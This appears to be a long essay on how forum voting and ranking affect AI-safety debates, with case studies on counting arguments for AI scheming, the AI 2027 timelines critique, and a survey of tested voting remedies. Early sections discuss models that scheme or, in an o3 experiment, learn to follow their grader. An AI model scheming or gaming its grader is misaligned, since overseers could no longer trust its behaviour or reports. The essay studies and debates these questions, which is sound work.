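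Suppose 100 possible goals would all lead to good behavior in training, and 99 of them would make the system a schemer. If all 100 are equally likely, the chance of getting a schemer is 99%. But if training makes the one harmless goal 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance falls to 99/1,099, or about 9%. The count is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how training weights the goals.

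In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) rejected the inference from "more possible schemers" to "schemers are more likely". They pointed out that a similar argument would imply that neural networks fail on new data. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new data than generalize correctly, yet trained networks often generalize well.

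In the most important reply, defenders of counting arguments said that nobody had meant to count every goal equally. They argued that training favors simple solutions, so simple goals should carry more weight. One standard weighting halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so a goal that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. On this view, networks generalize because the functions that work on new data tend to be simple, and the comparison with schemers fails. A defender can add that a schemer's goal could be very simple, since the system can work out by itself that it needs to behave well. Belrose and Pope doubt that simplicity favors schemers either, so the remaining dispute is about training and can't be settled by counting goals.

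One commenter agreed that treating all goals as equally likely was a very poor model, and thought that even the looser version of the argument was only weak evidence for scheming. Another argued that networks generalize well today because researchers spent years finding ways to make them do so. Nobody has yet found equally reliable ways to prevent scheming, so past success with generalization is little evidence about scheming. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and wrote that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention given how central they were to the debate about AI risk.

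One alignment researcher, who agreed with parts of the post, thought it read as though people had raised simplicity in response to a draft, and the authors had then added some doubts about simplicity without rethinking the argument. If that guess is right, the most important exchange took place in private before anyone could vote, and even a full revision history of the published post wouldn't include it.

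### Comparing scores in the counting dispute

Belrose and Pope's post has 84 points on the EA Forum. Only comments have an agreement vote, so this total combines votes from people who accepted the conclusion with votes from people who only wanted the argument discussed. The critics replied in comments, so the two sides' totals would not be comparable even if every voter had read the whole exchange.

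The available karma scores don't suggest that voters simply punished skepticism about AI risk. A week after Belrose and Pope's post, Turner published "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", which also argues against counting arguments and grew out of a memo inspired by a draft of theirs. It has 182 points on LessWrong. By contrast, the section on models that aren't schemers, which Carlsmith posted separately from his full report, has 14 points there and 6 on the EA Forum. Those low scores are no evidence that the section was worse, because it was one part of a long series and few people vote on every installment.

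Later experiments haven't settled the dispute, because none of them counts or weights the possible goals. The o3 experiment shows that one training run pushed a model toward following its grader, and both sides need this kind of evidence about training. But a model that follows its grader may have no hidden long-term plan, so it isn't necessarily a schemer. Højmark and colleagues also mention an older case, in which a program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and learned to run to the right instead. That case confirms that different goals can fit the same training, but it doesn't show how often training will produce a dangerous one.

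*Counting arguments in AI safety*, the general explanation of these arguments, opens with links to both critical posts, so its readers can easily find the criticism. Readers who start with Belrose and Pope's post may see only part of the discussion, because the two published it on a blog and crossposted it to LessWrong and the EA Forum, which left separate sets of comments. Carlsmith and at least one other critic copied their replies from one forum to the other, but most commenters don't do this.

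The researcher who suspected a last-minute change to the draft offered an explanation for the stalemate that doesn't involve votes. When people notice a gap in an argument they agree with, they can usually see how to repair it, so their confidence barely changes. They don't know how to repair a gap in an opponent's argument, so it looks fatal. Two people who disagree could read the full exchange with every score hidden, and each come away more confident. The researcher also thought this habit biased LessWrong's choice of curated posts. If so, it could affect what newcomers read even if voters were fair.

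### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 is a scenario about how AI might rapidly become superhuman. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a model of when superhuman AI might arrive. The model extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. On an exponential curve, each doubling of task length takes the same time. The model also gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

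A forecaster who adopts a faster-than-exponential curve has largely decided the answer before estimating how capable AI has to become. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 39 months, compared with 60 on an exponential curve. Twenty doublings take about 53 months, compared with 120. The faster curve can never take longer than 60 months (6 divided by 0.1), however many doublings are needed.

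On June 19, 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, published a long attack on this model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal (2025) argued that the group had no good justification for the faster curve, and that the alternative it called exponential wasn't really exponential. titotal also complained of unjustified graphs and of variables missing from the projections, noted that the model was only about 300 lines of code, and praised the group for being open to criticism.

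Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before publication. He had released an updated model on June 8, after titotal had written most of the article. titotal added a note to the introduction, giving the date of the update and writing that it improved on some of the objections but that most still stood. This is good practice for a critic because later readers can see that the article mostly addresses an earlier version, and they won't take every mismatch with the newer model for a mistake by titotal.

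The forecasters replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. They said that publishing it showed their reasoning and let others criticize and improve it. titotal mainly worried that people were basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and thought a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit with past data before anyone relies on it. One commenter asked which better model people should use instead, which is a reasonable question for someone who has to plan. But the lack of a better model doesn't make an unjustified curve more accurate.

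Other readers divided along similar lines, and a good deal of their discussion was about manners rather than mathematics. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted the critique's findings and called it phenomenal, but argued that flawed models can still be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance but argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places, and objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. In the comments on that analysis, someone who had helped with AI 2027, and who admitted to being biased, argued that the scenario's authors had tried unusually hard to make it persuasive only if its claims were true. Another user suggested that a title about made-up graphs would have been fairer than one that just called the forecasts bad. Someone replied that the critique covered much more than graphs.

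The critique has 286 points on the EA Forum, so voters there didn't bury an attack on a famous forecast. There is some evidence that its arguments deserved the score. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had looked through the simulation code independently and had set the probability of the faster curve to about zero because it seemed suspicious, a judgment that didn't depend on the critique's score. But the same person had missed several of the other problems titotal found. Another commenter praised the article after a "cursory read" while admitting to not understanding some of the criticisms of the modeling. If many voters were in that position, much of the score came from people who hadn't fully checked the arguments.

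The AI Futures Project published another model on December 31, 2025. Its announcement had 147 points on LessWrong in one listing, which isn't comparable with the critique's score on another forum. Someone who finds the critique today will learn about the June update from its introduction, but may not realize that another model followed six months later. The critique may now puzzle readers because it objects to claims that its target has since revised.

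The dates when AI reaches particular abilities won't show whether titotal was right about the model, because a curve can give the right or wrong year regardless of how well it is justified. A fairer test would run each version of the model on the data available when that version appeared, and compare its predictions for the next few months with what happened.

### A worldview abandoned in two weeks

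Turner's account of changing his mind also counts against the idea that forum scores determine what researchers believe. He says that in early 2022 he discarded his "entire alignment worldview" over two weeks because of arguments from Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the post on counting arguments. Turner had developed that worldview over four years, and LessWrong readers had upvoted the work. One of his posts from that period, about why optimal agents would tend to seek power, has 161 points.

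A few months later, he noticed the problem with reward in about ten minutes. While reading a paper that said agents "are trained to maximize reward", he asked himself what evidence there was for this and found he had almost none. In early 2023, an experiment seemed to contradict one of his theories, and he went for a walk to consider whether he had been wrong about all of it. He then discovered he had plotted the data incorrectly.

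Turner told these stories in an argument about whether comment threads change anyone's mind. Another researcher had said that nobody who has studied a question for years should be easily swayed by a short exchange, and that private, in-person conversation is the only good medium for such disputes. Turner came to disagree. He thinks commenters often focus on not looking wrong, and he partly blames LessWrong for drawing attention to social agreement.

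The account comes from one person's memory, and people may remember dramatic changes of mind better than the arguments they dismissed. Still, it shows that a researcher can give up a view that earned him karma when given good enough reasons. Most of Pope's arguments reached him through comments in shared Google documents, where nobody could vote on them. Forum readers can see nothing of those exchanges except a line at the top of the 2022 post that credits "many conversations with Quintin Pope".

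## Which changes to voting and ranking have been tested

Unlike the shared documents in which Pope persuaded Turner, a public forum needs some way to sort what people write. Most proposals therefore keep votes and change when readers see the votes or how the site uses them.

There are four kinds of evidence for these proposals. A randomised test compares readers or threads with and without the change. A test of the mechanism shows that the problem exists, but not whether the change fixes it. An observational study compares forums that chose the change with forums that didn't, or reanalyses old votes. Some changes are supported only by arguments.

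| Remedy | What it should fix | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding vote counts | Herding | Randomised test, with people paid to read science news |
| Delaying scores by minutes or hours | Herding after the first few votes | Observational |
| Showing scores below the text | First impressions based on the score | Mechanism only |
| Random order | Position bias | Randomised test, with people paid to read science news |
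| A reserved place for comments few people have seen | Late or unlucky comments | Mechanism only |
| Statistical correction of old votes | Herding and position bias | Observational |
| Karma calculated for each reader | Fake votes and poor judges | Argument alone |
| Bridging-based ranking | Voting by allegiance | Observational, on a social network |

The notices on r/worldnews are one of the few remedies tested in a randomised trial on a live forum. Agreement votes, marked edits and annual reviews don't seem to have been tested this way.

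### Hiding the count

Hiding scores should make votes more independent, because readers can't be swayed by a score they can't see. Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with planted upvotes shows that visible scores influence later votes, at least on a news site, but it doesn't show whether hiding them would lead to a better ranking.

Hogg and Lerman hid vote counts from some readers of science stories. Votes were more evenly spread without the counts, but hiding them didn't clearly help people pick out the appealing stories. When the most recently voted-for story came first, the correlation between a story's votes and its appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When the order was fixed, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. Chance could easily explain either difference, and with only 100 stories a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. There was clearer evidence that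 readers took longer when the counts were hidden.

A much larger experiment suggests that the first visible vote matters most. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Huang and Lin, 2026) describes a test on the Chinese social network WeChat that randomly showed users an advertisement with no likes, one like or all the likes it had received. According to HKUST (2025), Lin's university, the test covered 82 advertisements and more than 5.5 million views. A single visible like raised the rate of likes and clicks by nearly one percentage point. Clicking on an advertisement is very different from judging an argument, but if forum readers respond the same way, rounding scores or showing only "few" and "many" votes would leave much of the influence in place.

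Some users of Tildes, a small discussion site, proposed that kind of rounding after the site hid comment vote counts for just over a week. In *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, one of them suggested showing no more than 10 votes and shuffling the comments that had reached the limit, so a comment with 11 votes could appear above one with 43. This would help good comments that arrived a little late, but not the stranger's objection in the probe thread, which had only 4 points.

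The same user said the site had felt lonelier without counts, because nobody could tell whether anyone had read a comment. Another missed using counts to judge how good their own comments were. Others found hiding them a relief, and one said that a high score on a comment they disagreed with made them more likely to write an angry reply. The site had no comparison group, so these comments show only that hiding counts made the site socially worse for some people and better for others.

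Experience on bigger social networks is even less relevant to technical debates. X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing who had liked a post but kept the counts. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no detectable rise in likes for posts that people might be embarrassed to be seen liking. In an accompanying survey, 203 people were on average only slightly more willing to like such posts when likes were private. The change made likes on X more like votes on LessWrong, which have always been anonymous. Instagram tested hiding like counts and concluded that likes didn't matter much. Grosser, an artist who makes browser extensions that hide such counts, disputes this in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, because his users report feeling less anxious and less competitive. But those users chose to install the extensions,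 and their reports don't show whether hiding counts makes voting more accurate.

Hacker News has hidden other people's comment scores since 2011. Its founder, Paul Graham, explained in *Poll: Display points on comments?* that he wanted to stop exchanges in which people tried to score points off one another. He thought the change had worked to some extent, "but at a cost in other areas". Users cast 2,376 votes for showing points and 1,772 for hiding them, but the site kept them hidden.

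A month later, *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back?* (HNPoints, 2011) advertised a website for people who missed the scores. One user in the discussion blamed hidden scores for a sharp decline in quality, arguing that newcomers could no longer see what the community valued. Another replied that bad comments still turned grey, that people could still see their own scores, and that the site was declining no faster than before.

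Nobody in that discussion had measurements, and later changes were no easier to judge. Sam Altman wrote in *An Update on HN Comments* (sama, 2014) that a change to how Hacker News scored and ranked comments seemed to be working. But a moderator had also begun posting feedback in threads about what made comments good or bad, so either change could have caused any improvement. Hacker News still ranks comments by points and age, so votes still affect a comment's position and its position still affects its votes, even though the site hides the points.

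### Delaying the count

Since 2013, Reddit has let a subreddit's moderators hide each new comment's score for between one minute and one day. The votes still count, and readers can sort the comments to guess roughly which have the highest scores.

Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, studied 226 subreddits about software development and data science. They matched the 34 that hid scores, half of them for an hour or less, with 34 similar subreddits that showed scores, and compared the discussions over five and a half months.

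| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Blocks of code in replies, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Poor-quality replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The last three rows cover only posts that received a reply. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores discourage people from joining in, but reward those who put in more work, such as writing code. They had also expected hidden scores to produce longer discussions with more agreement and disagreement, since early comments would draw less attention, but they found little or no sign of this.

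This is the most relevant evidence on delayed scores because the subreddits are technical, but moderators chose whether to hide scores. Before matching, the subreddits that hid scores had about twice as many moderators and more than eight times as many subscribers on average. Matching reduces such differences but can't remove ones that nobody measured. For example, a subreddit for beginners might attract more replies and less code whether or not its moderators hide scores.

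Hiding scores could also raise the count of poor-quality replies without making the replies any worse. The count includes comments that moderators deleted and comments with a score of 0 or less, and since a Reddit comment starts at 1, a single downvote is enough. On Muchnik and colleagues' site, people who saw an unfairly low score often corrected it, which they can't do while the score is hidden. The result for links is also weak evidence, because its p-value was 0.03, and one result like that among 13 comparisons would be unsurprising even if hiding scores did nothing.

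How much delaying the display of scores should help depends on how many people vote during the delay. In the cascade model described earlier, the vote total ends up wrong about 15.5% of the time. If the site hides the score until a certain number of people have voted, those first votes are independent and later voters have better evidence to follow.

| Votes before the score appears | Chance that the final verdict is wrong |
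|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.2% |

In this model, hiding scores for an hour doesn't help a comment that gets two votes in that time, but it helps one that gets twenty a lot. It would therefore make more sense to hide each score until the comment has a set number of votes than for a set time. A time limit would still be needed so that scores eventually appear on comments that get few votes.

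### Turner's proposal and Habryka's objection

LessWrong shows a comment's author, karma and agreement score above its text. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, Alex Turner argues that this is unwise for a site devoted to finding the truth, because readers learn other people's opinions before they can form their own.

Turner suggests hiding karma and agreement scores for the first hour after someone posts a comment, and thinks this would probably help most. He would also move the author's name and both scores below the text, and hide readers' reactions to particular lines, shown as small icons in the margin, until the reader reaches the end. He thinks such reactions to his own comments have led readers to agree with him too much, and he sometimes sends people to his own website so that they can read without seeing reactions.

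He relies mainly on Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, though he also discusses Gwern's. He argues that an agreement score of +25 should influence readers more than a single comment saying "Upvoted". That is plausible, but neither experiment tested the effect of where on the page a score appears.

Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, objected that readers need scores to decide what to read. He said that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past, and that whether a comment has 2 points or 35 makes a big difference to whether he wants to read it. In his view, putting the score at the bottom "basically breaks the central cognitive operation" that people perform on the site. He argued that sorting by hidden scores wouldn't be enough, because a site has to mix new or low-scoring posts in with popular ones to find out what readers think of them.

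Turner replied that readers could glance at the bottom of a comment before reading it. Habryka thought this was too much work for long comments or nested replies. LessWrong already puts the scores at the bottom in its front-page feed, where it shortens comments so that the end is always easy to find.

Turner then moved toward a compromise. Since LessWrong has separate votes for quality and agreement, karma (the quality score) could stay at the top of a comment to help people choose what to read, and the agreement score could go at the bottom. Readers might still think a comment was good because of its karma, but they would have less reason to believe its conclusion. Someone who had tried similar designs hesitated because comments would take up more space and because newcomers learn from seeing the two scores side by side that LessWrong distinguishes between approving of a comment and agreeing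 with it.

One participant objected to hiding scores for the first hour for a different reason. They often give a strong upvote to a comment or post that has lost points for no good reason, then remove the vote once other people have upvoted, which they can't do without seeing the score. At −5, a post disappears even from the page that lists all posts, so an early downvote can keep readers from finding it. With LessWrong's vote weights, one strong downvote worth 7 points could do this to a newcomer's post that starts at 1. The participant was less worried about comments and nearly accepted the delay for them. They also suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people have downvoted it, which would reduce the role of luck without hiding scores.

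Some readers said that high scores instead make them more critical. One is more motivated to look for a serious flaw in a popular post, because finding it earns more karma. Another puts more effort into a correction when more people seem to be misled. If many people behave like this, hiding scores would make votes more independent but leave popular mistakes with fewer critics. A third reader hid scores when they joined LessWrong, lost much of their motivation to read anything, and turned the scores back on about a week later.

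Another commenter asked why LessWrong didn't settle the question with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a site. Someone replied that such tests are difficult on social platforms, and that they had learned almost nothing useful from hundreds of hours spent on them. One reason is that users who can't see scores still read comments and follow rankings shaped by users who can, so the two groups aren't separate.

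An experimenter could avoid the problem by choosing comments at random instead of users. One participant proposed adding small random errors to the displayed scores and checking whether votes shift in the same direction, which would measure herding without changing any real score. If comments average 5 points with a standard deviation of 8, and a displayed error changes the final score by 25%, the test would need about 640 comments in each of two groups. LessWrong had 4,826 posts in 2024, so at two comments per post the site would produce enough comments in about seven weeks. The main drawback is that readers would see some slightly false scores. The test also wouldn't settle Habryka's objection. That would require measuring how much good material people miss when they can't see scores.

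### Random order and reserved places

Showing each reader a thread's comments in a different random order directly addresses position bias. Every comment then gets about the same attention, and readers who arrive after a late objection is posted are as likely to see it as an early compliment.

Reddit has a setting that shuffles a thread's comments, hides their scores and collapses replies, as described in *Contest Mode*, a discussion among users of the Discourse forum software. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) reports that r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly, tried the setting on all new posts and found that it improved discussion. This is a second-hand account of an informal test, and the setting changes three things at once, so the test couldn't show that random order was responsible.

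Lerman and Hogg's experiment with science stories is better evidence. As Glenski and Weninger summarize it, random order produced the least biased ratings but could show people a lot of uninteresting material. Someone who stopped after 20 stories in random order would typically have missed at least half of the good ones that a ranking by votes would have shown.

A site can get some of the benefit while wasting less of readers' time by reserving one place near the top for a random comment and sorting the rest as usual. Suppose 2,000 people read a thread with 60 comments, and each sees one of the 59 lower comments in the reserved place. Each of those 59 then gets about 34 extra readers. If a quarter of them upvote a good objection and a twentieth upvote a dull remark, the objection gets about eight votes and the remark about two. Eight votes are enough to start moving the objection up, and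 each reader spends only a minute or so on a comment that may not be worth reading.

This works less well for an objection that arrives after most readers have left. If only 300 more people open the thread, each of the 59 comments gets about five extra readers. It would help more if the site gave the place to the comments with the fewest readers so far. Three late comments sharing it would get about 100 readers each, compared with the 60 estimated earlier for the stranger's objection in its ordinary low position.

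One participant in the discussion of Turner's proposal suggested a similar change, with three random comments shown at the top and their scores hidden. Another pointed out that even very popular LessWrong posts usually have only five to ten comments that aren't replies to other comments, so choosing three at random would nearly eliminate sorting. The first participant was willing to accept one. Most readers who want to can read everything in a thread that short, so reserving a place at the top matters much more on Reddit than on LessWrong. Nobody seems to have tested this on a technical forum.

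### Correcting votes after people have cast them

A site could also try to remove the bias from its existing votes without changing its pages. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) proposes a method that tries to estimate how people would have voted on an answer if it had been somewhere else on the page and had a different score.

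The method needs the order in which people voted. For each vote, it reconstructs where the answer stood and what votes it already had, then models the chance that the vote is positive:

P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

q is the answer's quality, which the method has to estimate. R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's length relative to the other answers, and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The numbers λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters respond to each. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

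Leaving length aside, suppose an answer's quality is fixed, with q = 0, λ = 1 and β = 2. If 80% of earlier votes were positive and the answer is in first place, the sum is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, which means an 86% chance that the next vote is positive. In fifth place with the same votes, the position term falls from 1 to about 0.33 and the chance falls to 76%. If the answer is in first place but earlier votes were evenly split, the chance is 82%.

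Liu and colleagues then find the values of q, λ, ν and β that best fit the recorded votes, with a penalty that keeps the values from becoming extreme. They use each answer's estimated quality to calculate its chance of an upvote across the range of positions and earlier votes found in the data, and rerank the answers by the average of those chances. Because the range is the same for every answer, an answer no longer benefits from a lucky position or lucky earlier votes.

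In a small example, two answers each get three upvotes, but one is always in first place and the other in second. The method estimates a slightly higher quality for the second-place answer (0.486 versus 0.466) because its upvotes were harder to get. In another example, one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other's votes alternate. Both total zero, but the first answer gets a lower estimate (−0.146 versus −0.118) because its downvoters went against a visible majority.

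The model predicts whether a vote will be positive but not whether a reader will vote, so it can't make up for votes that a comment never got. Liu and colleagues had no data on people who read an answer and didn't vote. The model's estimate for an answer with few votes also stays close to the average, because the penalty outweighs so little evidence. The stranger's objection, with 4 points, would therefore probably still be rated well below its true value.

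The method also assumes that length is the only feature of an answer that influences both its circumstances and the next vote. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that an answer's perceived quality affects only the next vote and not earlier ones. But quality attracts early votes too, so the method, like earlier studies, may have trouble separating quality from herding.

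In the first of two tests of the method, Liu and colleagues generated artificial votes on answers whose quality they had chosen. The method recovered the correct ranking better than vote totals did, but the votes came from the same model that the method uses to interpret them, so the result shows only that the calculation works if the model is right.

They also tested the corrected ranking on real votes from the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Since nobody knows the true quality of those answers, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate the tone of the comments under each answer and how helpful the answer was. The corrected ranking matched the tone of the comments better than vote totals did in 95 communities, and it matched the helpfulness ratings better in 97.

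The improvement was modest in most of the communities for which the paper gives details. On the politics site, vote totals ordered about 54% of answer pairs the same way as the helpfulness ratings, and the corrected ranking matched the ratings for 63%. On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the shares were about 55% and 57%. On the discussion site for programmers who compete to write the shortest code, vote totals did slightly better than the corrected ranking.

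The two checks are also not fully independent, because GPT-4o gave both ratings in answer to one prompt, which told it to consider the comments when judging helpfulness. A friendly comment could therefore raise both ratings. Comments are also biased, since people write them on answers they have seen, often when they can see the score. Ratings from specialists who saw only the question and the answers would be much better evidence, and collecting them for a few hundred questions would be affordable.

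Liu and colleagues also report that voters in mathematical communities conform strongly to the majority but respond little to an answer's position. They measure conformity by how likely people are to vote with the majority rather than against it, which partly reflects the quality of the answers. Mathematicians who check a correct proof will all upvote it, even if none of them looks at the score. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues detected no herding among IT comments.

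An existing forum could easily test the method by calculating a second ranking without showing it to anyone. Adopting it would make rankings harder to check. Anyone can check a total of upvotes minus downvotes, but an author whose comment fell five places because of λ and β would have to trust the site's calculation.

### Karma that differs between readers

In EigenKarma, the volunteers' prototype mentioned earlier, a reader who upvotes someone gives that person a little trust, and some of it passes on to anyone that person has upvoted. A post's score then depends on how much the reader trusts the people who voted for it.

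Suppose a reader has given three upvotes to Ann and one to Ben. In a simplified version of the method, Ann gets three quarters of the reader's trust and Ben gets one quarter. If half of Ann's share passes to the people she has upvoted, and she has upvoted only Cleo, then Cleo gets 0.375, even though the reader has never heard of her. A post that Ben and Cleo upvote then has a score of 0.625 for this reader. A million fake accounts could upvote another post without raising its score for this reader, because nobody the reader trusts has upvoted those accounts.

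By early 2023, the volunteers were trying EigenKarma in a few small communities, including Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. No evaluation seems to have followed, so only arguments support it. A forum could compare it with ordinary karma by calculating both scores for each user from old votes and checking which better predicts what that user upvotes next.

Even a good result would show only that EigenKarma finds posts people like. In a dispute with two sides, readers who upvote one side will mostly see the votes of people who agree with them, and both sides can think their argument won. Nobody trusts newcomers yet, so their posts start with no audience. The student who arrives two years later would have no voting history, so the site would still need a common score to show her.

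The system also poses a privacy risk, because someone can open a new account, upvote one person and see from the resulting scores roughly whom that person trusts. The developers acknowledged this and thought the system would have to be optional.

### Ranking by agreement across camps

Bridging-based ranking gives the most weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can see how it selects which notes to show.

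At its core is a model of a single rating, in which 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The two viewpoint numbers can be positive or negative. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without information about raters' politics, so people who tend to rate the same notes the same way get similar viewpoint numbers. The note term is what remains after accounting for viewpoint, and X shows a note if that term reaches about 0.4.

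Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and twenty belong to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.4 and every rater term is zero.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger camp | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Total | 86 | 85 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.35 | 0 |
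| Note term | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The first note wins an ordinary vote. In the model, its ratings fit a note term of 0.25, because 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.3 for the smaller one. The second note has 85% approval in both camps, so the model attributes none of that approval to viewpoint, and only this note appears. The real system also penalizes large values, most heavily in the note term, so it tends to attribute a note's ratings to viewpoint when viewpoint could explain them.

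Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai, Namazi and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 published notes and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Medical questions often have an official answer to check against, so this is weak evidence about notes on subjects where specialists disagree. It also doesn't show that bridging did better than a simple majority would have.

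Coverage is much poorer. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes had never reached the public. Some were rightly withheld, but a correct note also stays hidden if too few people rate it or if one camp rejects it.

Notes also arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, so roughly three quarters of the reposts must already have happened by the time a note appeared. Objections posted late in a forum thread likewise miss people who have already read it.

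The main objection to using such a system in technical debates is that opposing camps can agree on a false claim or divide over a correct one. If nobody had checked the test sentences in the probe thread, people who liked probes and people who didn't might both have accepted the 95% figure, and the post would have received a high bridging score. If Belrose and Pope were right about counting arguments, but readers who worry about scheming rejected their post and other readers accepted it, the model would attribute much of the post's support to viewpoint. It would rank the post below a bland summary of the dispute that everyone liked, even though the post's argument ought to settle the dispute.

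Bridging would still correct one distortion. On a forum where two thirds of voters belong to one camp, its members can push any comment they like to the top, and bridging removes most of that advantage. An objection is also more impressive when it persuades even a few people who wanted it to be wrong than when it pleases only allies.

This depends on people falling into stable camps that the model can find. The alignment disputes give mixed evidence of such camps. Turner, Belrose and Pope agreed about counting arguments, and Pope's ideas also influenced Turner's post on reward, so someone's view on one question may help predict their view on another. But Byrnes and Ngo each accepted part of Turner's argument and rejected part of it, and Turner had recently abandoned the opposite view. Whether a test set overlaps with the training data shouldn't divide people into camps. On questions like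 that, the viewpoint term would be near zero and the bridging score would be close to an ordinary average.

Small forums also have too few votes. The model can estimate someone's viewpoint only if they have rated many things that other people have rated too. A comment with six upvotes, all from one side, might be excellent or merely partisan, and the model can't distinguish the two. Forum users don't vote on most of what they read, and a missing vote doesn't mean disapproval.

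LessWrong and the EA Forum could test, before changing their sites, whether the stable camps that bridging relies on can be detected from their past votes. They could hide a tenth of those votes from the model and see whether it predicts them better with the viewpoint term than without it. If the term doesn't help, no stable camps can be detected from the forum's votes. If it does, the forum could see which comments a bridging score would move up and ask specialists whether those comments deserved more readers.
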